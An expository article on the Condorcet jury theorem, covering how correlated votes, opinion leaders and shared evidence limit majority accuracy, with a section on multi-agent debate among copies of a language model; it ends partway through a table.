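# Deliberation, voter independence and the Condorcet jury theorem

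## The jury theorem, its independence premise and debate among copies of a model

The Condorcet jury theorem gives conditions under which a group's majority vote is more reliable than any single member's judgment, and under which adding members makes it more reliable still. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published it in 1785 in a book on probability and voting. Political theorists have since used it to argue that large democratic bodies can make good decisions, and computer scientists rely on the same reasoning when they combine the outputs of several programs.

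According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), the theorem was largely forgotten after Condorcet's death until Duncan Black revived it in a 1958 book on committees and elections. Black himself doubted that elections have a correct outcome at all. The philosopher John Rawls doubted that votes could ever be independent enough for the theorem to apply.

Rawls's worry is hard to dismiss because people usually talk before they vote. Deliberation, meaning any exchange of answers, reasons or evidence before the final vote, can teach voters something they did not know, but it can also lead them all into the same mistake. The same problem arises in recent research where several copies of a language model answer one question, read one another's answers, and then have their votes counted.

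### The theorem and its arithmetic

The Condorcet jury theorem concerns a question with two possible answers, one of which is correct whatever the voters think, such as whether a defendant committed the crime. An odd number *n* of people vote, so there can be no tie. The first premise is that every voter has the same competence *p*, the probability of giving the correct answer over a stated class of questions, and that *p* is greater than one half. The second is unconditional independence: across the whole class of questions, whether one voter is right does not affect the probability that another is right. Under these premises, majority accuracy, the probability that the majority's answer is correct, rises as the group grows and tends to 1.

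Under these premises the number of correct votes behaves like the number of heads in *n* tosses of a biased coin. Majority accuracy is therefore the sum of the binomial probabilities of every result in which more than half the votes are correct:

$$M_n(p)=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

With three voters of competence 0.6, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.648, a modest gain on 0.6. Larger groups gain much more, as List and Goodin (2001) calculated in *Epistemic Democracy* for groups of 11 or more. The table combines their figures with others calculated directly from the formula.

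| Competence | 3 voters | 11 voters | 51 voters | 101 voters | 1,001 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.648 | 0.753 | 0.926 | 0.979 | almost 1 |
| 0.51 | 0.515 | 0.527 | 0.557 | 0.580 | 0.737 |
| 0.49 | 0.485 | 0.473 | 0.443 | 0.420 | 0.263 |
| 0.40 | 0.352 | 0.247 | 0.074 | 0.021 | almost 0 |

To see why accuracy rises, add two voters to a group of *n* = 2*k* + 1. The newcomers can change the outcome only when a single vote separates the two sides. If the correct side is one vote short, they rescue it when both are right; if it is one vote ahead, they sink it when both are wrong. Subtracting the probability of the second event from that of the first gives the change in majority accuracy:

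$$M_{n+2}-M_n=\binom{2k+1}{k}\,[p(1-p)]^{k+1}\,(2p-1)$$

The last factor is positive when *p* exceeds one half, and the other factors are all positive. At competence 0.6, going from one voter to three adds 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.048 to the majority's probability of being correct, raising it from 0.6 to 0.648.

The limit follows from the law of large numbers. The share of correct votes has mean *p* and variance *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, which shrinks as the group grows. The majority is wrong only if that share falls below one half, at least *p* − ½ from its mean. By Chebyshev's inequality, which bounds how often a quantity strays far from its mean, the probability of this is at most *p*(1 − *p*)/[*n*(*p* − ½)²]. This bound goes to zero as *n* grows, which is enough for the proof, although the bound is crude. For 101 voters at competence 0.6, it is 0.24, while the true error rate is 0.021.

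When *p* is below one half, the factor 2*p* − 1 is negative, so each added pair of voters makes the majority less likely to be right, and its accuracy tends to 0. The rows for 0.40 and 0.49 mirror those for 0.60 and 0.51, since a voter who is right 40 per cent of the time is wrong 60 per cent of the time. The vote count alone can't show whether average competence is above or below one half, so other evidence is needed. Goodin points out in *Politics, Philosophy & Economics* that a 60–40 result in a large electorate fits an average competence of either 0.60 or 0.40.

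In their handbook chapter *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann respond to the fear of incompetent majorities by arguing that systematic incompetence is unstable, because voters who discover that they are usually wrong can reverse their judgments. This works for a voter with a track record across many questions, but it helps little on a single misleading question, where a generally reliable voter has no reason to suspect a mistake.

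### Independence and the secret ballot

Condorcet stated his assumptions in words: voters have equal insight, they vote in good faith, and "none of the Voters has any influence on the voices of the others" (Barnett's translation, in *The French Connection*). The binomial formula requires a stronger condition than this absence of influence, which a secret ballot seems designed to secure. The probability that any set of voters are all right must equal the product of their separate probabilities.

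If two voters of competence 0.6 are independent, the probability that both are right is 0.36. If the first is right on 60 of 100 questions, the second should be right on about 36 of those 60 and about 24 of the 40 that the first got wrong, which is 60% of each group. Knowing whether the first voter was right on a question should not help predict whether the second was.

Voters who never meet can fail this test. Dietrich and Spiekermann give the case of a trial in which guilt is easier to recognise than innocence. In an invented example, half the defendants are guilty, and each juror is right with probability 0.8 when the defendant is guilty and 0.4 when the defendant is innocent. Average competence is 0.6, so two independent jurors would both be right with probability 0.6² = 0.36. But two jurors in sealed rooms are both right with probability ½ × 0.8² + ½ × 0.4² = 0.40. If one juror is right,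 the probability that the other is right rises from 0.6 to two thirds, because the case was probably the easier kind.

A secret ballot stops one vote from causing another, but it does not remove common causes, which influence several votes at once, such as a shared witness report or an overheated courtroom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as a tempting mistake to infer that votes are independent because they don't influence one another. It adds that common causes usually produce positive correlations, so voters tend to be right or wrong together. Condorcet knew that his opening assumptions were generous. Barnett notes that Condorcet went on to study voters who had unequal insight, acted in bad faith or swayed one another, and that he thought this work necessary before anyone applied the theory in practice.

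### More than two answers

Many questions have more than two possible answers, and requiring each voter to be right more than half the time then seems demanding. List and Goodin showed that plurality voting, in which the answer with the most votes wins, does not need this requirement. Suppose that each voter independently picks among *k* options with the same set of probabilities, and is more likely to pick the correct option than any particular wrong one. Then the correct option is more likely to win than any other, and its probability of winning tends to 1 as voters are added.

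The proof of the first part pairs vote counts. For any count in which a particular wrong option wins, swapping its total with the correct option's total gives a count in which the correct option wins. The swapped count is more probable because each voter is more likely to vote for the correct option than for the wrong one. The correct option is therefore more likely to win than the wrong one. The second part again follows from the law of large numbers. As the number of voters grows, the vote shares converge to the underlying probabilities, and the correct option has the highest probability.

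The group's accuracy therefore depends on how far the correct answer leads the next most likely one. With five options and probabilities of 0.35 for the correct one, 0.20 for the runner-up and 0.15 for each of the rest, 101 voters choose correctly with probability 0.974, although each voter is wrong about two times in three. With three options at 0.34 for the correct one and 0.33 for each of the others, the probability is only 0.489 with 1,001 voters. With eleven voters it is 0.268, lower than the 0.34 for a single voter, because List and Goodin count a tie for first place as a failure and near-equal options often tie in small groups.

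By the same reasoning, a large group voting by plurality will converge on a wrong answer if each voter is more likely to choose it than the correct one, for example with probability 0.40 against 0.35. The same happens in a yes-or-no vote when each voter has less than a one-half chance of being right.

### Copies of a language model as voters

A language model is a program trained on a vast body of text to predict how a text continues. Given a question, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Two settings control the draw. A temperature near zero concentrates the probability on the most likely token, so that token is almost always drawn, while higher temperatures spread the probability more evenly. Nucleus sampling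 limits each draw to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share, such as 90 per cent.

The same model can give different answers to the same question because an early random draw can change the rest of its working. Over many runs on one arithmetic problem, it might give the correct answer 45 per cent of the time, one particular wrong answer 30 per cent of the time, and various other wrong answers the rest of the time. These percentages correspond to List and Goodin's voting probabilities. On this basis, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) apply the plurality result to model outputs in *Debate or Vote*. In their analysis, if agents answer independently from the same starting beliefs and the correct answer is the most probable one, their vote becomes almost certain to be right as agents are added, even if each agent's probability of being right is far below one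 half.

Copies of a model are separate runs of one language model with the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine its predictions. Copies differ only in random sampling, in the prompt (the instructions and question they receive) or in their context (any other text in front of them). Unlike jurors, who may hear the same witnesses but have had different schooling, copies have identical training, including its gaps and misconceptions. If one copy is most likely to misread a question in a particular way, then so is every other copy with the same prompt and context, and adding copies will only reinforce the error.

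The simplest way to use copies as a jury is self-consistency, which samples many answers without communication and takes the most frequent. Debate adds an exchange between the copies before the vote. In Choi and colleagues' description, each of *N* agents first answers the question on its own. In each round that follows, all agents simultaneously produce new answers after receiving the question again, along with the previous answers of the agents they can observe, including their own. After *T* rounds, the most frequent final answer wins. With *T* = 0 the procedure is an ordinary vote, which provides a baseline for measuring the effect of the exchange.

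Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, ran this procedure with three copies and, in their main experiments, three rounds of revision. They also ran a reflection control, in which each copy revises for the same number of rounds without seeing the others' responses. A model that gets another attempt also gets more computation and may correct itself without help, so only the difference between debate and reflection is evidence that communication has an effect.

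Suppose that three copies of a model initially answer A, A and B, so a majority vote would give A. If B is correct and the copy that chose it included a step the other two missed, debate may persuade them to switch to B and so correct the majority's error. But the copy that answered B may instead defer to the other two, leaving the group unanimous and wrong. If A is correct, the same deference makes the group unanimous and right. A reader who sees only three matching final answers cannot tell which of these happened. Batra and colleagues note that three agreeing agents may amount to three pieces of evidence or to one decision copied across a network.

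Discussion can make every voter more accurate and still make the majority less accurate. Under the jury theorem, eleven independent voters of competence 0.6 have a majority accuracy of 0.753. If discussion raised each voter's competence to 0.7 without making them less independent, majority accuracy would rise to 0.922. If it raised competence to 0.7 but also made all eleven always give the same answer, majority accuracy would fall to 0.70. Voters who always agree would each need a competence of 0.753 to match the majority accuracy they had before discussion.

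Real discussions fall somewhere between those extremes, and the balance can shift as they go on. According to *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026), early rounds of debate often combine useful criticism with low correlation between agents, whereas later rounds bring smaller gains and higher correlation, so accuracy rises and then falls. The kind of question also seems to matter. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small language models as judges that mark an answer correct or incorrect, and none of its debates beat the strongest participant working alone. The paper's explanation is that a bare yes or no gives the other agents little to examine, so a confident error can spread to an agent that had been right. An argument with visible steps at least gives them something to check.

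## How correlated votes change a majority's accuracy

In the invented trial where jurors recognise guilt more easily than innocence, two jurors with an average competence of 0.6 are both right with probability 0.40, not the 0.36 that independence requires. Error correlation, written ρ, puts gaps like this on a common scale. Score each voter 1 when right and 0 when wrong, let *p* be the competence of both voters, and let *p*₂ be the probability that both are right. Then

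$$\rho=\frac{p_2-p^2}{p(1-p)}$$

The numerator is the covariance of the two scores, and the denominator is the variance of either score. Independent voters have ρ = 0, and voters who are always right or wrong together have ρ = 1. The two jurors have ρ = 0.04/0.24, or one sixth.

Voters can agree often even when their errors are uncorrelated. Two voters who err independently and are each right on 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions agree on 82 per cent of them. Pivato (2016), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, takes the extreme case of two perfectly reliable voters, who always agree but make no errors, so the covariance of their errors is zero.

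### The effective number of voters

The share of correct votes in a group is the average of the members' scores. To find its variance, start with the sum of the scores. The variance of a sum is the sum of the separate variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair. With *n* voters there are *n* variances of *p*(1 − *p*) and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of ρ*p*(1 − *p*). Dividing the total by *n*² turns the sum into an average:

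$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar X)=\frac{p(1-p)\,[1+(n-1)\rho]}{n}$$

When the correlation ρ between votes is zero, the variance of the share of correct votes is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. When ρ is positive and fixed, the variance approaches ρ*p*(1 − *p*) as the group grows. The share of correct votes then does not converge to *p*, so the proof from the law of large numbers no longer works.

A group of *m* independent voters would have variance *p*(1 − *p*)/*m*. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for *m* gives the effective number of voters:

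$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

As *n* grows, the effective number of independent voters approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it. At ρ = 1/6 the limit is 6, and three voters count as 2.25 independent ones, eleven as about 4.1, and 101 as about 5.7. Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to detect in a small sample of questions, makes 101 voters count as about 50 independent ones and a group of any size count as at most 100.

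The ceiling depends on every pair being correlated, as happens when one influence reaches everybody. Suppose each voter's errors correlate at 0.3 with those of ten neighbours and with nobody else's. The variance is then four times that of an independent group of the same size, so the effective number is *n*/4, which grows without limit as *n* increases. Pivato proves more generally that a large group can still find the right answer when only voters directly linked in a social network have correlated errors, provided that the average number of links per voter grows more slowly than the population.

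### What Ladha, Berg and Kaniovski proved

Ladha (1992), in *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech, and Correlated Votes*, showed that majority accuracy still tends to 1 when the average correlation between voters is small enough. Pivato's theorem, which extends the result to plurality voting and many other rules, requires the average covariance between voters to fall to zero as the group grows. For a yes-or-no vote, average competence must also stay above one half by a fixed margin. The result then follows from Chebyshev's inequality, as it does for independent voters, because the variance of the average vote still falls to zero.

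The condition is sufficient but not necessary. For example, voters might be right with probability 0.55 on half the questions and 0.65 on the other half, and vote independently within each half. The correlation between any two of their votes across all the questions is then about 0.01, however large the group. The majority's accuracy still tends to 1 as the group grows, because each voter is more likely to be right than wrong on both kinds of question.

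The variance formula also yields a guarantee for groups of finite size. A one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality bounds the probability that a quantity falls at least *d* below its mean by *V*/(*V* + *d*²), where *V* is its variance. Put *d* = *p* − ½, insert the variance of the average vote, and require the result to be no more than 1 − *p*, the error rate of a single voter. The majority is then at least as accurate as one voter whenever

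$$\rho\le 1-\frac{n}{n-1}\cdot\frac{p-\tfrac14}{p^2}$$

The limit is 0.018 for 101 voters of competence 0.6 and 0.13 for 101 voters of competence 0.8. As the group grows, the limit approaches (1 − 1/(2*p*))², which is 1/36, or about 0.028, at competence 0.6. The guarantee is cautious because it holds for every pattern of dependence with the given competence and correlation. For example, the limit is negative for eleven voters of competence 0.6, although eleven such voters do far better than one if they vote independently.

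*Condorcet's jury theorem, dependency among jurors* (Berg, 1993) instead assumed a particular pattern of correlation, which Pivato describes as draws from an urn. In a Pólya urn, each draw makes further draws of the same colour more likely, which imitates opinions spreading from voter to voter. For example, an urn might start with three balls marked "right" and two marked "wrong". Each voter draws a ball, votes accordingly, and returns it with one more of the same kind. Every voter has competence 0.6, but two voters are both right with probability 3/5 × 4/6 = 0.40, so ρ is again one sixth.

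Berg found that a group voting this way is more reliable than an individual, but its accuracy does not approach 1 as the group grows. With the urn just described, majority accuracy is 0.629 for three voters and 0.662 for eleven, and it tends to 0.688. The early draws matter most because, if they add several wrong balls, later voters rarely reverse the trend. Berg also studied draws without replacement, in which each correct vote makes the next one slightly less likely to be correct and majority accuracy does tend to 1.

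Kaniovski (2010), in *Aggregation of correlated votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, worked with finite groups and built their joint probabilities from the correlations themselves. Kaniovski and Zaigraev (2026), in *Dynamics of jury competence with correlated judgments*, restate the simplest version of this approach. All voters have the same competence, every pair has the same correlation, and the model sets every correlation among three or more voters to zero. Majority accuracy is then

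$$M_n(p,\rho)=M_n(p)-\tfrac12(n-1)\,\rho\,(p-\tfrac12)\,M_n'(p)$$

where *M*ₙ(*p*) is the accuracy of independent voters and *M*ₙ′(*p*) is the rate at which it rises with competence. For voters better than chance the correction always lowers accuracy, and for voters worse than chance it raises it. With three voters the gain over a single voter works out as *p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1)(1 − 3ρ). The group therefore beats one member only if ρ is below one third, whatever the members' competence. At competence 0.6 and ρ = 1/6, half the gain is left, and accuracy is 0.624 instead of 0.648.

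Adding voters can lower a majority's accuracy in this model. Eleven voters with the same competence and correlation have an accuracy of 0.570, which is lower than that of one voter alone. The model permits only a narrow range of correlations, with a maximum between 1/(*n* − 1) and 2/(*n* − 1), because a higher correlation would produce negative probabilities. Kaniovski and Zaigraev therefore recommend it for committees and expert groups, not electorates.

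In their 2026 paper, competence and correlation change over time. Jurors learn, but growing consensus correlates their votes and slows their learning. When all the model's rates are equal, juries of three or five end up less accurate than one person learning alone, and only juries of seven or more can overtake that person. The harm from consensus is an assumption of the model, so the result shows how large a jury must be to outweigh that harm, not whether real juries suffer it.

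### Copying an opinion leader

*Modelling dependence in simple and indirect majority systems* (Boland, Proschan and Tong, 1989) develops models that apply both to committees and to machines that work only when most of their parts do. One of these models has become the standard account of an opinion leader. The leader does not vote but forms an opinion, which is right with probability *p*. Each voter separately either copies that opinion, with probability *r*, or makes an independent judgment that is also right with probability *p*.

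Overall, each voter is still right with probability *p*. Once the leader has formed an opinion, however, the voters' chances shift together. If the leader is right, each voter is right with probability *p* + *r*(1 − *p*), which is above one half. If the leader is wrong, each voter is right with probability *p*(1 − *r*). A large majority can survive the leader's mistake only if this second figure also exceeds one half, which means

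$$r<1-\frac{1}{2p}$$

Suppose each voter has competence 0.6 but sometimes copies a leader who is also right with probability 0.6. If voters copy less than one sixth of the time, the majority's accuracy tends to 1 as the group grows. If they copy more often, it tends to 0.6, because the majority in a large group almost always agrees with the leader. With 101 voters, accuracy is 0.979 under independence, about 0.915 if they copy a tenth of the time, and about 0.62 if they copy three tenths of the time. In that last case most voters still use their own judgment, but their 60–40 lead is too small to outweigh the copied votes when the leader is wrong.

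Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, restates the model in terms of correlation. Two voters' scores move together only when both copy, which happens with probability *r*², so their covariance is *r*²*p*(1 − *p*) and their correlation ρ is *r*². The copying threshold of one sixth therefore becomes a correlation threshold of 1/36, or about 0.028. The one-sided Chebyshev bound gave the same threshold for large groups. In the leader model, a large group's accuracy drops from near certainty to that of one voter at exactly the correlation where the general guarantee stops applying.

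Karge's paper also gives a formula for the minimum accuracy of groups of any size, but the result can be far below their actual accuracy. For the 101 voters who copy a tenth of the time, the formula gives a minimum of about 0.59, while their actual accuracy is about 0.915. The formula is more useful for finding the threshold than for predicting how a particular committee will perform.

The leader need not be as competent as the voters. If the leader's competence is *q*, Karge finds that the covariance between any two voters is *r*²*q*(1 − *q*), whatever their own competences. A leader who is always wrong therefore produces no covariance, because the leader's influence never varies. But if voters of competence 0.6 copy such a leader with probability *r* = 0.3, each is right with probability only 0.42, and the majority of a large group is nearly always wrong. This harm can't be detected from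 correlation alone, but it can be seen in the voters' competence after the leader has influenced them.

A competent leader can make the majority more accurate in a small group and less accurate in a large one. If eleven voters of competence 0.6 each copy a leader of competence 0.9 half the time, their majority accuracy rises from 0.753 to 0.897. With a thousand such voters, the majority would be almost certain to be right without a leader, but copying the leader limits its accuracy to about 0.9. Pivato credits Estlund (1994) with showing that leaders can improve a majority's reliability under certain conditions, while *Are good leaders truly good* concludes that reliable leaders can be bad for a democracy and unreliable ones good. Both can be true in the leader model, depending on how many people follow the leader, how large the group is, and whether the voters would have done well without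 a leader.

### Why correlation does not settle accuracy

Three voters are enough to show that competence and correlation together still leave majority accuracy open. Call the probability that all three are right *p*₃. Adding up the probabilities that each of the three pairs is right counts the unanimous case three times, when it should count once. Majority accuracy is therefore

$$M=3p_2-2p_3$$

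Competence and correlation determine *p*₂ but not *p*₃. At competence 0.6 and ρ = 1/6, *p*₂ is 0.40, and *p*₃ can lie anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4. As *p*₃ rises across that range, majority accuracy falls from 0.8 to 0.4.

| Three voters, each of competence 0.6 | None right | One right | Two right | All right | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, ρ = 0 | 0.064 | 0.288 | 0.432 | 0.216 | 0.648 |
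| ρ = 1/6, lowest accuracy | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| ρ = 1/6, Kaniovski's model | 0.112 | 0.264 | 0.336 | 0.288 | 0.624 |
| ρ = 1/6, highest accuracy | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

In every row, the group casts an average of 1.8 correct votes per question, but the rows differ in how those votes are distributed across questions. In the lowest case, each question gets either three correct votes, one more than a majority needs, or only one, which is too few. In the highest case, most questions get exactly two correct votes, and many of the errors fall on questions that all three voters get wrong. Such a question lowers the majority's accuracy no more than one that only two voters get wrong.

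In these figures, correlation harms the majority's accuracy in two ways. It can reduce the gain from voting, leaving the majority more accurate than a single voter but less accurate than independent voters would be, as with 0.624. It can also make the majority less accurate than a single voter, as with 0.4. Neither happens in the highest row, where voters' errors are positively correlated but the majority is still more accurate than it would be if they voted independently. All three patterns have the same effective number of voters, 2.25, because that number measures only how much the share of correct votes varies.

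Majority accuracy can vary just as much in larger groups, even when competence and correlation are fixed. The next table keeps competence at 0.6 and ρ at one sixth in every row except the first, and changes only the source of the correlation. In the second row, all voters share a single verdict on one question in six and vote independently on the rest.

| Source of the correlation | 3 voters | 11 voters | Very large group |
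|---|---|---|---|
| None (ρ = 0) | 0.648 | 0.753 | 1 |
| One shared verdict on a sixth of questions | 0.640 | 0.728 | 0.933 |
| Pólya urn | 0.629 | 0.662 | 0.688 |
| Leader copied with probability 0.408 | 0.631 | 0.647 | 0.600 |
| Trial with guilt easier to recognise | 0.624 | 0.617 | 0.500 |
| Kaniovski's model | 0.624 | 0.570 | Not possible |

The rows are almost identical with three voters but have diverged by eleven. When voters share a verdict on only a few questions, the loss of accuracy is limited because voting still helps fully on the others. In the trial, jurors usually reach the wrong verdict when the defendant is innocent, which is half the cases. Adding jurors makes the majority more reliable when the defendant is guilty and less reliable when the defendant is innocent, until it is right only in the guilty cases. A measured correlation of one sixth could come from either process,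 so a researcher deciding whether to add voters has to find out which one produced it.

Peleg and Zamir (2010), in *Extending the Condorcet Jury Theorem to a general dependent jury*, proved that a very large group cannot approach certainty if the variance of its share of correct votes stays above (*p* − ½)(1 − *p*), where *p* is the mean share. If the majority is almost always right, the share of correct votes must almost always lie between one half and one. A share with mean 0.6 varies most within that range when it is one half on 80 per cent of questions and one on the other 20 per cent, which gives a variance of 0.04. Dividing by *p*(1 − *p*) = 0.24 gives a correlation between votes of one sixth, above which the group cannot approach certainty.

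So at competence 0.6, no large group with a common correlation above one sixth can approach certainty, whatever the pattern. Below one sixth, whether a group approaches certainty depends on the pattern. For every permitted combination of mean and variance, except where voters are always right, Peleg and Zamir construct a group that fails to approach certainty, so staying within the limit does not guarantee success.

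Negative correlation, where one voter's error makes another's less likely, can raise accuracy above the independent level by spreading the errors out. If five voters draw without replacement from the urn with three right balls and two wrong ones, each has competence 0.6, but exactly three are right every time, so the majority is always right. Five independent voters with the same competence would have a majority accuracy of 0.683. The correlation in the urn is −1/4, the lowest that five voters can have. Because the variance of the number of correct votes cannot be negative, ρ must be at least −1/(*n* − 1), so the scope for negative correlation across all pairs shrinks as the group grows.

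Researchers found the same effect when combining classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories. In *Is Independence Good For Combining Classifiers?*, Kuncheva, Whitaker and colleagues found that a group of dependent classifiers can be much more accurate than its individual members. In *Limits on the majority vote accuracy in classifier fusion*, Kuncheva, Whitaker and Shipp (2003) describe a "pattern of success", in which every pair has the same negative dependence. For three voters of competence 0.6, the best arrangement has exactly two right on 90 per cent of questions and none right on the other 10 per cent. The majority's accuracy is then 0.9, and the correlation between each pair of voters is ρ = −1/4.

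Negative dependence between votes has no straightforward relation to a majority's accuracy. With three voters of competence 0.6 and ρ = −0.1, the majority's accuracy can be as high as 0.864 or as low as 0.592, slightly worse than one voter's. In the low case, all three are right on 20.8 per cent of questions, two on 38.4 per cent and only one on the remaining 40.8 per cent. The errors are spread out enough that at least one voter is right on every question, but the majority is wrong whenever only one is.

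Groups with negatively correlated votes are also hard to find. In *A theoretical analysis of the limits of majority voting errors*, Ruta and Gabrys (2002) consider negatively correlated classifiers very unlikely in real problems and their benefits usually unattainable. Among people too, common causes usually make votes positively correlated, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

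## Common causes and the conflict between independence and competence

Voters who never communicate can still make the same mistake. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) illustrate this in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* with a government that asks a panel of economists in late 2007, as US house prices start to fall, whether a recession is coming. The government forbids them to talk to one another and adopts the majority's answer. If published figures make the banks look healthier than they are, most reasonable economists who rely on them will miss the coming crash. The economists may also share a faulty theory, such as the assumption that the prices of certain credit default swaps (contracts that insure against a borrower's default) are only weakly correlated. Bad weather could also affect their forecasts by giving them all a headache that day.

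The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups these influences into shared evidence, shared ways of thinking (a language, a set of concepts, a method) and shared circumstances that have no bearing on the answer, such as heat or noise. Each can correlate votes, as the defendant's guilt or innocence did for the jurors in sealed rooms.

### Holding common causes fixed

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach stated the general principle in *The Direction of Time* (1956) that if two things are correlated and neither affects the other, they have a common cause, and the correlation disappears among cases in which that cause is the same. Dietrich and List illustrate this with flu in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (2004). Sore throats and fevers tend to occur together because flu causes both. But among people with flu, those with a sore throat are no more likely than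 the rest to have a fever, and the same is true among people without flu.

Votes can behave in the same way. Suppose voters face yes-or-no questions of two kinds. On 70 per cent of them, the shared evidence is sound, and each voter is right with probability 0.8. On the other 30 per cent, it is misleading, and each voter is right with probability 0.2. Within each kind, voters err independently, because the remaining influences are private, such as how well each slept or how closely each listened to a witness.

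Suppose the evidence is sound on 70 per cent of questions, where each voter has a 0.8 chance of being right, and misleading on the other 30 per cent, where that chance is 0.2. Each voter's overall competence is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. If two voters err independently on any given question, both are right on 64 per cent of the questions with sound evidence and 4 per cent of those with misleading evidence, or 46 per cent overall. If their votes were also independent across all questions, both would be right only 38.4 per cent of the time. Their errors therefore have a correlation of about 0.32, although neither voter influences the other. In general, if all voters are equally competent on any given question and err independently on it, the covariance between two votes equals the variance of competence across questions.

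In *Independent Opinions?* (2013), Dietrich and Spiekermann use a causal network, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, to work out which facts an analyst must hold fixed for votes to be independent. They prove that votes are independent given all their common causes, provided no vote influences another. A jury theorem requires the correctness of votes to be independent, so they also hold the correct answer fixed. They call the correct answer and the common causes together the "problem".

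Adding the correct answer to the list is usually harmless, but sometimes it creates a correlation. Suppose two parties will form a coalition only if both want one, and each is willing with probability 1/2, independently of the other. One expert studies the first party and another the second, and each predicts a coalition exactly when their party is willing. Their predictions are independent. But if no coalition forms and the first expert predicted one, the second party must have been unwilling, so the second expert predicted none. Each expert is right with probability 3/4, and both are right with probability 1/2, below the 9/16 that independence would give. Such cases arise only when the correct answer depends on the voters' separate private evidence, which is unusual in a trial.

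### Dietrich's dilemma

Dietrich (2008) begins *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified* with a tempting argument for both premises, which fails because its competence claim is about a case drawn at random from many, while its independence claim is about a single case. According to this argument, judges' competence exceeds one half because they are right in most criminal cases, since cases with badly misleading evidence are the exception. Their secret votes are independent because, once the evidence and discussion in a particular case are fixed, nothing remains that could correlate them.

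When we consider a single case, independence is defensible, but nobody can know whether competence exceeds one half. An observer may see that the evidence strongly suggests guilt and infer that nearly every juror will vote to convict. Each juror's competence is then close to 1 if the defendant is guilty and close to 0 if the defendant is innocent, and the observer can't tell which without already knowing the right verdict. Dietrich and Spiekermann's handbook chapter gives the example of an innocent defendant who looks exactly like the murderer captured on a security camera, a case that jurors will rarely get right.

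Once the case is fixed, voting can also add very little. If the jurors share all the relevant evidence, their votes can differ only because of private distractions such as hunger or a bad night's sleep. Dietrich points out that a perfectly rational juror would ignore these distractions and so vote the same way every time. Such jurors satisfy the independence premise only because their votes involve no chance.

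If the case is allowed to vary, competence above one half becomes plausible for any natural class of questions, although a critic can always invent a class containing only the questions that a given voter gets wrong. But the votes are no longer independent. If a defendant is guilty and 99 of 100 jurors have voted to acquit, the most likely explanation is that the evidence was misleading, so the last juror has probably voted to acquit too.

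Many versions of the theorem hold only the correct answer fixed. The votes are still not independent under this condition, because even when we know that the defendant is guilty, the 99 votes help predict how another juror will vote. Holding the correct answer fixed can also undermine competence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a panel asked whether global temperature will rise by 2.3 degrees. If the true answer is yes, the panellists will probably still say no, because the evidence will fit slightly different figures just as well.

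| Facts held fixed | Independence | Competence above one half |
|---|---|---|
| None | Implausible | Plausible |
| The correct answer | Implausible | Plausible for many questions |
| The correct answer and all common causes | Plausible | Implausible for every question |

The independence and competence premises are logically compatible. If voters were better than chance at every problem, both would hold with all common causes fixed. But courts, parliaments and expert panels all face some misleading problems.

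Dietrich and Spiekermann's 2012 paper shows that the two plausible assumptions, independence within each problem and competence averaged over all problems, are not enough for the jury theorem. Suppose half the problems are easy, with competence 0.99, and half are difficult, with competence 0.49. A single voter is right 74 per cent of the time. A very large group is right only 50 per cent of the time, because it is almost certain to solve the easy problems and almost certain to fail the difficult ones. Accuracy declines slowly with group size, and a group of 101 is still right about 71 per cent of the time.

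Dietrich's distinction also helps with an old disagreement about whether discussion before a vote undermines independence. Rawls thought it does. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron replied that being persuaded by someone's argument is different from copying their vote. Dietrich thinks each side is right about a different kind of probability. Secret votes can be independent given a particular discussion, but they are correlated across many cases, since a persuasive bad argument may mislead several voters at once.

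### Jurors with the same evidence

The classical theorem assumes that votes are independent once the correct answer is held fixed, so that each vote is a separate signal of the facts. Dietrich and List argue that real jurors instead all vote on the same body of evidence, drawn from the traces a crime leaves. The law even requires jurors to rely on this shared evidence and ignore anything they learn outside the courtroom. If the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the crime scene, adding a thousand jurors provides no new evidence, because they all consider the same hair.

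Their model defines competence as the ability to read evidence. For any body of evidence there is an ideal interpretation, the verdict of a hypothetical observer who makes the best possible use of it without knowing the truth. Each juror reaches that verdict with a probability above one half, perhaps 0.95 when the evidence is overwhelming and 0.55 when it is confusing. Given the evidence, jurors vote independently. If *q* is the probability that the ideal interpretation is correct and *p* is the probability that a juror reaches it, the same for all evidence, then majority accuracy is

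$$A_n=q\,M_n(p)+(1-q)\,[1-M_n(p)]$$

where *M*ₙ(*p*) is, as before, the accuracy of *n* independent voters. The first term covers sound evidence that the majority reads correctly. The second covers misleading evidence that the majority misreads, which happens to give the right verdict. As the jury grows, *M*ₙ(*p*) tends to 1 and majority accuracy tends to *q*. A large jury is almost certain to read the evidence as the ideal observer would, but that doesn't help when the evidence is misleading.

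The voters who are right with probability 0.8 on 70 per cent of questions and 0.2 on the rest fit this formula, with *q* = 0.7 and *p* = 0.8. The last column of the table shows independent voters with the same overall competence, 0.62.

| Voters | Accuracy on sound evidence | Accuracy on misleading evidence | Overall accuracy | Independent voters of competence 0.62 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.620 | 0.620 |
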